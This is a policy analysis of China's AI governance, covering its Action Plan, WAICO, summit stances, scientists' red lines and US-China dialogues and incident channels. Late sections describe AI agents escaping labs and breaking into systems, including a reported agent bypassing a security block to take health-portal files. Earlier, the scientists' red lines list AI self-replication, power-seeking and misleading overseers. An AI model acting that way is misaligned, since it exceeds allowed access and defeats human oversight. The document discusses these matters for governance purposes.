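| TC260's safety frameworks | No legal duty | A binding rule based on the proposed registration threshold |

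Officials would probably hear about the discovery anyway, because large companies have Party committees and their executives talk regularly to regulators and local governments. But a company racing its domestic rivals would have reason to keep the discovery quiet, and an official responsible for AI Plus might treat it as good news.

The company's managers could stop the work, and so could its ethics committee if the project came under review. The CAC could withhold registration, but the company could keep using the model internally. To order a halt to the research directly, the government could use Article 59 of the National Security Law, which provides for security reviews of key technologies that may affect national security. The article sets no threshold or procedure for AI, so the leadership would have to decide case by case.

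Beijing has used broad powers of this kind against technology companies before. It blocked DiDi's app. It also stopped the foreign purchase of Manus, an AI agent company, and ordered the parties to undo the deal, as China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* recounts. Both cases concerned foreign investors or markets, so they show that officials can act forcefully against a successful company, but not that officials would do so because its technology was too dangerous to develop.

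A comprehensive AI law could create a duty to report such discoveries and a procedure for halting the work. Caixin Global (2025) described the law as stalled when the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law instead. In August 2026, Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. Until such a law exists, the leadership could quietly order a laboratory to stop, and later let it resume, without citing a published threshold.

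## The 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan and China's multilateral proposals

Chinese officials have published far more, both at home and abroad, about managing AI already in use than about when to stop developing it. Their fullest international proposal is the Global AI Governance Action Plan, a list of 13 recommendations that Premier Li Qiang announced at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Only one of the 13 is mainly about safety. It calls for risk testing, information sharing and emergency response. Governments would need all three to deal with a dangerous AI system together, but the recommendation sets no limit on how capable AI systems may become.

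### Earlier initiatives, 2023 and 2024

The plan builds on the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced on 18 October 2023 at a Belt and Road forum in Beijing. Washington had tightened its chip controls the day before, and Britain was about to host the first AI safety summit. The Initiative asserts that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI. It opposes "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" that interfere with that right.

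The Initiative also recommends a testing system based on levels of risk and asks developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The line Xi used on human control in July 2026 was therefore nearly three years old. Unlike his warnings about risk, it seems to have begun as a message to foreign audiences.

In 2024 China took its proposals to the United Nations. In March it co-sponsored an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. On 1 July the General Assembly adopted China's own resolution by consensus, with American support. That resolution was on capacity building, or helping poorer countries acquire the skills, data and computing power to use AI. Neither resolution is binding. China followed with an action plan on capacity building that September and released a progress report on it in October 2026, according to Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to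 explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026).

### Li Qiang's speech and its timing

At the 2025 conference, Li called on countries to coordinate on AI's development and security and proposed a new organisation to help them do so, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *China's Premier Li Proposes Global AI Cooperation Organization* (2025) reports. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and listed a shortage of chips among the obstacles to progress. He also said the world urgently needed more agreement on how to balance development and security. Li did not name the United States, but his remark about chips appears to refer to US export controls.

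ANSI (2025), the American standards institute, notes that Li spoke a few days after the White House released its own AI Action Plan. That plan, *Winning the Race*, called for exporting American AI to allies and countering Chinese influence in international bodies. China's plan, which emphasized solidarity and sharing, looked like a reply to it.

The timing is weak evidence that China's plan was a response to the American one. Trump ordered the American plan in January 2025 with a 180-day deadline, and the Shanghai conference takes place every July, so Chinese officials could see months ahead that the two would nearly coincide. They can hardly have drafted 13 points in the three days between them. They may have sharpened the contrast at the last moment, but most of the content comes from the 2023 Initiative and Xi's remarks to the Politburo in April 2025.

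### The thirteen points

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' official English text of the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) lists the conference as the plan's publisher. No other government negotiated or signed the plan, and it contains no deadlines, budget or division of tasks. Most of its sentences begin with "We need to".

| Subject | Points | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Development and use | 1, 2, 3, 9 | Joint research, fewer technology barriers, wider use in industry and public services |
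| Infrastructure and resources | 4, 6, 7 | More data centres and clean power, shared data, standards for energy and water use |
| Open source | 5 | Cross-border communities, shared documentation, safety guidelines |
| Standards | 8 | Dialogue among standards bodies, faster work on security and ethics |
| Safety | 10 | Risk testing, shared information, emergency response |
| United Nations | 11 | The UN as main channel, a scientific panel, a global dialogue |
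| Capacity building | 12 | Infrastructure, laboratories, training and data for developing countries |
| Companies and researchers | 13 | Exchanges between firms, think tanks and officials |

On development, the Global AI Governance Action Plan encourages "bold experimentation and exploration" and calls on countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers". American export controls are the most obvious barrier, though the plan doesn't mention them. It also calls for faster construction of computing power and data centres, and for a "unified computing power standard system". Such a system could make it easier for buyers to replace Nvidia's chips with Huawei's, though the plan doesn't give this as a reason.

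On open source, the Action Plan calls for sharing technical documentation and for the open flow of "non-sensitive" technology. The word "non-sensitive" would let any government, including China's, withhold what it considers sensitive. On standards, the plan supports the International Telecommunication Union and two other established bodies, and emphasises the role of industry. This suits large Chinese companies, which can afford to send engineers to the meetings.

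### The safety provisions

Point 10 calls for timely risk assessment and "targeted prevention and response measures", leading to a safety framework that countries widely accept. It also proposes managing AI by category and level of risk, building a system to test and evaluate risks, sharing information, and developing an emergency response to "AI safety risks and threats". These measures resemble those Xi had ordered at home three months earlier, so the point is probably not only for show.

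The rest of point 10 covers data security, secure development standards, and research to make AI systems safer and easier to interpret. The Action Plan also suggests open platforms where countries could share good practice, and ways of tracing AI services to prevent misuse.

Some useful safety provisions appear under other headings. Point 9 calls on governments to regularly assess the safety of the AI they use in public services. Point 12, on capacity building, mentions platforms for the "mutual recognition" of safety assessments, under which one country would accept another's test results. Point 13 encourages companies from different countries to cooperate on safety in particular fields. An agreement on frontier AI would need shared tests of some kind, and mutual recognition could be a start. It could also help Chinese companies export their models, since a regulator in Pakistan or Ethiopia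 could accept tests done in Beijing.

### What the plan leaves out

The plan includes no ceiling on computing power or capability, no red lines for developers, and no duty to pause. It proposes no inspections or other means of verifying what a country's laboratories are doing. It doesn't mention loss of control, AGI, frontier models or military uses of AI. It even replaces the Initiative's line on human control with the vaguer term "controllability".

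Point 4 calls for every country to build more computing power, which would be hard to reconcile with a ceiling on it. The point on open source also conflicts with strict control, because once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, and no emergency response can recall every copy.

A general plan for all countries is perhaps the wrong place to look for a red line. Few of the governments Li was addressing could train a frontier model, and those without large AI companies had more reason to care about access to AI. The US government would also have dismissed detailed limits written by China. Still, the omissions show that China did not use its main international proposal to ask for restraint in frontier AI development, even from other countries.

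### WAICO's members and powers

The organisation Li proposed became the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On the day of the speech, Global Times (2025) described it as China's "practical response to the call of the Global South", and Xi used nearly the same words a year later. Ma Zhaoxu of the foreign ministry said WAICO would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. Xi took the proposal to the Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea in November 2025.

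Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the World AI Cooperation Organization's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, at a ceremony with representatives of 29 countries. Caixin Global (2026) lists Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon among the founding members. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Belarus, Serbia and Cuba.

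Eight more countries signed at the end of July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. Their names appear in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), a notice from Fudan University. By November the foreign ministry counted 38 founding members. The United States has not joined, and China is the only member named here with a company near the frontier.

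The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) summarises WAICO's founding agreement. WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, though Caixin Global notes that it is outside the UN system. The agreement commits it to cooperation, governance, and the development of AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The ministry's summary mentions no power to make binding rules, inspect laboratories, demand information or order a halt. The International Atomic Energy Agency also promotes a dangerous technology while guarding against its misuse, but its statute provides for inspectors.

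WAICO's mandate includes safety, but only in general terms. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists safe and ethical AI among the objectives, after international cooperation and wider access to AI. Chinese officials put even more weight on access. According to Xinhua, when the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun described WAICO's work in November, he said it would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South, and did not mention risk.

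WAICO is also barely operating. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and China was the first member to do so. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper *Economic Daily*, praised China for ratifying in less than four months and argued that cooperation on governance could not wait. Guo was still talking about getting the organisation running. WAICO would probably still have few staff and no tested procedures if American AI progress accelerated in early 2027.

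### China's record at the summits

Britain, South Korea, France and India have each hosted a large international summit on AI. China attended all four and endorsed the main text at three.

| Meeting | Main text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministerial statement | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
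| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Summit declaration | Endorsed | Endorsed |

The Bletchley Declaration is the best evidence that China will join Western governments in recognising extreme risk. Its signatories accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intended or not, and that people might have trouble controlling them. The signatories promised to cooperate on these risks but took on no obligation to limit them.

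The Seoul statement went further. Ministers agreed to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe unless reduced, and to develop proposals before the next summit. China sent a representative to the ministers' meeting but did not join the statement, the text that came closest to setting limits. Beijing may have disliked the idea of thresholds or been unwilling to accept a text drafted mainly by the United States and its allies. The second explanation fits its complaints about exclusive clubs.

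Countries that signed the Paris and New Delhi texts agreed to less. The Paris hosts shifted the emphasis from extreme risk to access, sustainability and economic benefit. China sent a vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, who outranked the vice-minister it had sent to Bletchley. His rank may reflect Beijing's relations with France as much as its interest in the agenda. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris statement, so China looked more cooperative than either while conceding little. The New Delhi declaration was also voluntary.

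France published a more demanding text, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), on 9 November 2026. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed it. Neither China nor the United States did. The signatories promised shutdown mechanisms, outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text was too weak.

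China's absence from such a small group is weak evidence that it opposes the content, since governments often prefer declarations they have helped to write. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), as published by the Government of the Netherlands, states that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, and Guo had told reporters much the same in September. That month, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human supervision of the most advanced AI, and France itself did not join them, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

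### The UN and Guterres's call for a framework

China's officials consistently describe the UN as the main channel for governing AI. The Action Plan backed two new UN bodies, an independent scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a month before the General Assembly settled their terms. The panel assesses evidence without prescribing policy and the dialogue is open to every government, but neither can stop a company from training a model.

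In Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN secretary-general António Guterres urged governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year and to give it independent, credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verifying risks, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports.

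Beijing does not appear to have replied to him directly. Its closest response came on 8 December, when a reporter asked the foreign ministry about a different proposal. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had said he would support a global, verifiable pause in AI development if it included China. The ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied that China wanted a global framework based on "broad consensus", and that measures against loss of control should be improved promptly, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026).

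Euronews' *China says it backs global framework for AI safety* (2026) describes Mao's answer as agreement with calls to keep AI safe and under control. That is accurate, but her reported remarks neither accept nor reject a pause, and they do not mention verification. Much of her answer repeated the closing passage of Xi's July keynote. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) shows that Guo had also drawn on that passage on 15 September, when reporters asked about earlier calls from American executives to slow down.

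Mao's tone was still milder than the ministry's first reaction. On 14 September, two days after Amodei asked companies to slow down, Guo warned that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). By December the ministry was responding to a more drastic proposal without accusing anyone. This may mean that officials had begun to take the idea seriously, or only that they had settled on safer wording.

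China and Guterres both want a multilateral framework, and Xi has asked for one "at an early date". Guterres also wants a deadline, verification and independent oversight. China would have to let outsiders examine its leading laboratories if it accepted these terms, so accepting them would be a stronger signal than supporting a framework in principle, which requires little of China, particularly while Washington resists one. In September 2025 an American official told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies.

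### Influence in developing countries

Many foreign observers see these proposals as a bid for influence. The provisions on infrastructure, open source and capacity building offer developing countries things they want and Chinese companies can supply. A government that trains its officials in China, builds on Chinese open models and adopts compatible standards will find it harder to switch to American products. Chinese scholars discuss the politics openly, though in more flattering terms. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), published by CISS, a Tsinghua University centre, presents WAICO as a stronger voice for the Global South.

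Xi made these offers more specific in the July 2026 keynote, promising developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, AI application centres with six regional groups, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. He made no comparable offer of joint safety tests or shared incident reports. Chinese ministries issued a plan the same day for international cooperation in eight areas, including data, computing power and open source, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

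China could seek influence and still leave other countries better off, since many lack computing power and a say in the rules for AI. But if influence were its main aim, China would have reason to keep its models competitive. If American models pulled far ahead, Chinese models would appeal less to the governments Beijing is courting, and Chinese officials would have another motive to speed up.

### Groundwork for managing risk together

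The main evidence for a more cautious purpose is point 10, which proposes shared information about threats and a joint emergency response. These measures would do little to win China support from countries that mainly want access to AI, so a bid for influence alone does not easily explain them. Mutual recognition of safety assessments and support for the UN's scientific panel also fit a cautious purpose, although both can serve commercial or diplomatic ends. China's signature at Bletchley is some further evidence, because China accepted language on catastrophic harm alongside the United States.

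WAICO's membership counts against this reading. An organisation without the United States can help its members prepare for cyberattacks or misuse, but it cannot monitor the American laboratories where an intelligence explosion would probably begin. China could argue that the United States was free to join, but it designed an organisation that could succeed without American membership, as one would expect if it cared more about influence.

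The two purposes are compatible, and Beijing probably has both. So far, however, it has funded and set deadlines for access and capacity building, while the provisions on joint risk management remain general. We can therefore be more confident that China is using these proposals to gain influence now than that it would use them to share control of a dangerous technology. The latter depends on negotiations that have hardly begun.

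Multilateral negotiation is also slow. World leaders agreed in September 2024 to create the scientific panel and the global dialogue, but the General Assembly took eleven months, until August 2025, to adopt resolution 79/325, which set their terms. Neither body has power over companies. A framework that required broad consensus on frontier models would take longer, and an American acceleration might be over before it was agreed.

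An arrangement between the two leading countries could be much quicker, and Guo left room for one in September 2026. Asked whether the new dialogue with Washington marked a change in China's position, he repeated that the UN was the main channel and also called the bilateral dialogue "an important pathway" (Global Times, *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude*, 2026). Chinese officials could cite point 10 to justify exchanging warnings with the United States in an emergency, but they would first have to agree with the Americans on whom to call and what to disclose.

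## Safety dialogues among scientists and talks with the US government

Chinese and Western scientists agreed in March 2024 that no AI system should be able to improve itself without human approval. The Chinese and American governments have agreed on much less. By early December 2026 they had affirmed that people should control the use of nuclear weapons, and had promised a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. None of these commitments limits how capable either country's models may become.

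### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring senior researchers from China and the West together for a few days at a time. The first took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, an English country house. Its conveners were Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who had moved to Tsinghua. The participants asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

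The second dialogue, in Beijing in March 2024, produced the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. Geoffrey Hinton signed it along with the four conveners. Under its five red lines, no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
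- carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

The red line on self-improvement matters most for an American acceleration. It also covers an AI system that builds new systems at least as capable as itself, a loop that could cause an intelligence explosion. But the signatories did not define "approval" or "assistance". A company whose model did nearly all the research could have a manager sign off on each new version and argue that it had not crossed the line.

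The signatories also asked governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, so that officials would know about the most advanced systems in their countries and could stop the dangerous ones.

In Venice in September 2024, the group warned that a loss of human control could be catastrophic for everyone, and asked governments to prepare for emergencies together and fund independent research on verification. The group issued its next statement in Shanghai in July 2025, just before that year's World AI Conference. Hinton travelled to China for it. The signatories wrote that some AI systems had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their makers' controls. They asked developers to test models thoroughly before release and allow outside evaluation, and asked governments to agree on red lines that other countries could verify.

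The scientists signed as individuals, and their statements do not bind any laboratory or ministry. The organisers also invited people who already took the danger seriously, whereas many other Chinese experts have called loss of control unrealistic. But Yao and Zhang are among the best-known computer scientists in China, and in October 2025 both went further, signing an international statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. No Chinese official has publicly endorsed such a ban.

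### Other unofficial meetings

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have held private talks on AI and national security since 2019. John Allen, a retired American general, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, led them in the early years. Experts from the two institutions have discussed which targets AI-enabled weapons should never attack. They also compiled a glossary of AI terms, because Chinese and American participants often meant different things by the same word.

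In January 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that scientists and policy staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had also held two private meetings with Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023. The Shaikh Group, a mediation organisation, arranged the meetings. The Chinese side included people from Tsinghua and state-backed institutions.

Chinese academics are unlikely to attend such meetings without official permission, and officials can ask them afterwards what the Americans said. This makes the meetings a good way to carry ideas into the Chinese system. They are less useful for finding out what the leadership thinks, since a professor who knew would have good reason not to tell foreigners.

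### Whether the scientists' ideas reached the leadership

The best-known sign of influence is Xi's phrase "international public good", which Scott Singer traced to the scientists' meeting in Venice. The scientists had argued for controlling AI by calling AI safety a global public good, meaning that every country gains when any country makes AI safer. Xi used the phrase for AI itself, so if his drafters did borrow it, they changed it into an argument for sharing the technology.

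TC260's proposal to register the most capable AI systems has drawn less notice, but it came six months after the Beijing statement and is close to what the scientists had asked for. TC260 could also have taken the idea from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report very large training runs.

Some of the scientists have access to officials. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who has taken part in the dialogues, chairs the expert committee that wrote China's 2021 ethics norms for AI. In June 2024, Xi wrote to Yao to mark Yao's twenty years of teaching at Tsinghua. The published text of the letter is about training talented students and doing original research, though some foreign commentators took it as a hint that Xi shared Yao's fears about AI.

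So the ideas have probably reached the people who draft standards and advise ministries. There is no comparable evidence that the Politburo has discussed the red lines, and no binding Chinese rule includes the red line on self-improvement.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from the science ministry, the economic planning agency and the cyberspace regulator.

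The White House described the Geneva talks as candid and constructive, and said the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. China's account put more emphasis on the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI, and on China's objection to American restrictions on its AI industry. The Americans had gone to discuss the technology's dangers, but the Chinese treated chip controls as part of the same subject. The two governments did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

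The two governments reached one agreement. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that the two countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments published the commitment in nearly the same words, and CCTV still cited it in October 2026, so Beijing has not quietly dropped it.

The Lima commitment is narrower than the one the United States made in 2022, which was to keep a human involved in all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The Lima text covers only the decision itself, so a commander could comply with it while relying on an AI system's false report of an incoming attack.

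According to CCTV, CNN reported in September 2026 that a chatbot used by US intelligence analysts had misidentified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. People made every decision in this case, but American forces were still preparing to board the ship when officers looked at the report again and discovered that AI had helped to write it.

The Lima commitment also required little of either country. Neither is known to have wanted AI to launch its missiles, and neither offered a way to check that the other kept its word. The commitment shows that Xi will accept a principle about AI jointly with an American president, but not that he would give up a capability he wanted.

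### AI moves into the trade talks

Xi told Trump in South Korea in October 2025 that AI was a promising area for cooperation. CCTV reports that during Trump's state visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the two leaders agreed to hold government talks on AI. Fudan University (2026) judged that the visit moved AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. In the US, however, DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* described the promise of the new channels as uncertain.

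The talks took four months to begin. When Agence France-Presse asked on 7 September whether they would take place that month, Mao Ning of the foreign ministry said only that the two sides were in contact about AI, according to Phoenix, a Hong Kong broadcaster.

They finally met in New York on 20 September, during a round of trade negotiations led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng for China and by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer for the United States. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report carried by China Daily, devotes one sentence to AI, at the end. Four days later, China's commerce ministry spokesman called the meeting the first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had already discussed AI outside that mechanism,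 in Geneva two years earlier.

He Lifeng is a member of the Politburo and reports to the top leadership, while Yang Tao was a department head in a ministry with little power over AI companies. Matt Sheehan's rule is that the Chinese officials who talk to Americans often lack real power, and by that standard the move was a clear improvement. Its disadvantage was that He Lifeng and Bessent also negotiate over tariffs, soybeans and rare earths, so either can offer progress on AI in return for something else, or withhold it.

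The foreign ministry no longer seems to be in charge of the subject. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked Mao when the new dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao suggested asking the responsible Chinese authorities, according to Wallstreetcn, a financial news site.

### Two versions of the September agreement

Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit on 23 September. The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026) reports that Trump wrote online the next morning that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is". According to the Chinese account of the talks, summarised in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. Xi also repeated his call for human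 control of AI, while Trump resisted new curbs on the technology, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

The two governments announced the outcome on 26 September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which lists AI seventh. The White House published a fact sheet, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes its main passages.

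| Point | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the technology | "Super intelligence" or "SI", which both sides agreed to use | AI |
| The forum | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Its subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next meeting | By November | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

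The passages match almost phrase for phrase apart from the name of the technology, so negotiators had probably settled the text together. In both versions, the two sides agree only to exchange views, which requires neither to change anything.

*China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), published by Xinhua, a State Council news agency, follows the foreign ministry's wording. Both Chinese texts call the November meeting the "next" one, so Beijing seems to count the New York talks as the dialogue's first session.

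### What "super intelligence" means in these texts

Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. CCTV reports that on 29 September, three days after the fact sheet, he ordered the US government to use the new term. In American official documents, it can now mean anything from a customer-service chatbot to superintelligence in the technical sense. A dialogue on "SI" is therefore a dialogue on AI in general, and its name isn't evidence that the two governments are discussing technical superintelligence.

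According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House presented the wording as agreed by both leaders. Chinese officials may have agreed to let the Americans use it, but the foreign ministry did not use it in its own list. Chinese journalists also distance themselves from it. Phoenix put the Chinese translation, 超级智能, in quotation marks in a headline that November.

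The difference could cause trouble in an emergency. In Chinese, 超级智能 is also a term for superintelligence proper, which some Chinese scientists want to ban. If an American official sent Beijing an urgent warning of an "SI incident", the Chinese official would first have to work out whether a chatbot had leaked data or an American laboratory had lost control of something much more dangerous. The Brookings and Tsinghua glossary was meant to prevent this kind of confusion.

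After meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November, Trump told reporters that they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into its definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

### The Shenzhen meeting

At a dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he hoped the Shenzhen meeting would lead the two countries to share methods for testing models and set up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reports that he called for more cooperation in trade, technology and culture, and its account of his speech does not mention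 AI risk. On this evidence, Washington was keener than Beijing on practical arrangements, even though Xi had spoken more about safety.

On 16 November, in the tense days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules, and Mao was asked about a US agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. She objected to "closed and exclusive small circles" in AI, China News Service reported, but said Beijing and Washington were still in touch about the leaders' meeting.

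Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Xi called on the two countries to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI. His reason, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), was that regulation could hamper innovation.

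Trump then announced "joint guardrails". RIA Novosti, the Russian state news agency, understood him to mean that he and Xi had agreed to work out joint safety measures. That fits the rest of the evidence better than the other reading the phrase suggests, that they had already agreed on a set of limits. Trump could oppose global rules and still want a private arrangement with Xi, but neither government has published a list of guardrails, and China's short record of the meeting adds little.

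Bessent gave the most specific account in a CNBC interview the next day. He said the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries the Reuters report of the interview.

If Bessent described it accurately, this agreement covers far more than the Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. It is also less certain, because both governments published the Lima commitment in writing, while the details from Shenzhen come from one American official on television. The words "involved" and "major" are vague enough to allow almost any existing weapon. For example, an army could let software choose targets, have an officer approve them in a batch, and claim that a human was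 involved.

In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. China's minister of state security had given a similar warning about American models two months earlier. Bessent wanted to cooperate on incidents while staying ahead, so Xi can hardly have taken the American offer as an invitation for both countries to slow down.

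### Whether the November round took place

The two governments had promised another round of the dialogue in November. AI came up when the leaders met in Shenzhen, and Bessent had planned to hold the consultations there, so both sides may count the summit as the promised round. There is no clear public evidence that officials met separately to discuss model testing or incidents, and neither government appears to have published a date, delegation or agenda for such a meeting. In his interview, as AsiaOne reports it, Bessent talked about what the presidents had agreed and did not mention a separate session.

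Specialists had hoped for modest results in November. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Sheehan said at a Brookings event in October that he hoped for a structured, continuing dialogue and a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents that cross borders, and Kyle Chan of Brookings thought both were feasible. The public record doesn't show that either was in place by the end of November.

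Reports conflict on whether the incident channel is operating. In early October Kevin Rudd, the president of the Asia Society, told CCTV that, as he understood it, the channel had started running. But five weeks later, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) paraphrased Bessent as saying that the two countries "are establishing" it. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

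Bessent had been working on the channel himself, so his description deserves more weight than Rudd's second-hand one. Both could be right if officials had exchanged phone numbers by October but had not yet agreed on when to call. Governments keep such arrangements confidential, so the channel may be further along than it looks. But neither side has reported using it, and outsiders cannot confirm that it works.

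### What an incident channel can do

Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American laboratory and breaks into the computers of a Chinese power company. Chinese security officials would see an attack from American IP addresses and might well conclude that US intelligence was behind it. They could retaliate within hours. If an American official could first reach them, identify the model, list the IP addresses it was using and ask for help in blocking it, the Chinese officials would have a reason to wait before retaliating.

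This case is realistic. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face that summer. CCTV recounts that in June another OpenAI agent, which was collecting medical data, had got past a security block and into the Australian government's health data portal, where it took internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI apologised publicly on 28 September.

The Australian case also shows the weakness of a government channel, which is that governments can pass on only what they know. Chinese companies have no clear legal duty to report a dangerous discovery inside their own laboratories, so Beijing might have nothing to share. Either government might also hesitate to admit a failure. A detailed warning would reveal how the model got out and which systems were vulnerable, and the other side's spies could use both. Zhong Yan blamed American permissiveness in an essay on the Hugging Face affair,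 which suggests how Chinese commentators might respond if Washington admitted a failure.

Chan suggested starting with what he calls "selective sharing". The two sides would first exchange limited information, perhaps only about incidents already public, and share more over time. He also stressed that Chinese officials needed approval from the top before they would engage at all.

Many commentators have compared the channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. CCTV points out that this was really an encrypted telegraph link, which the two governments agreed on in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and put into use that August. A closer precedent is the 1971 American-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, which obliged each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that could lead to a nuclear explosion. Because the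 agreement specified the trigger, an officer did not have to decide during a crisis whether an event was serious enough to report. Berkowitz noticed that the September agreement on AI has no such trigger.

China's record with hotlines is poor. After an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter in April 2001, senior Chinese officials went hours without answering the US ambassador's calls. In February 2023, when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Working telephone lines existed in 2023, but in a crisis Chinese officials tend to wait until the leadership has settled on a position, and an AI agent in a network would keep moving through it in the meantime.

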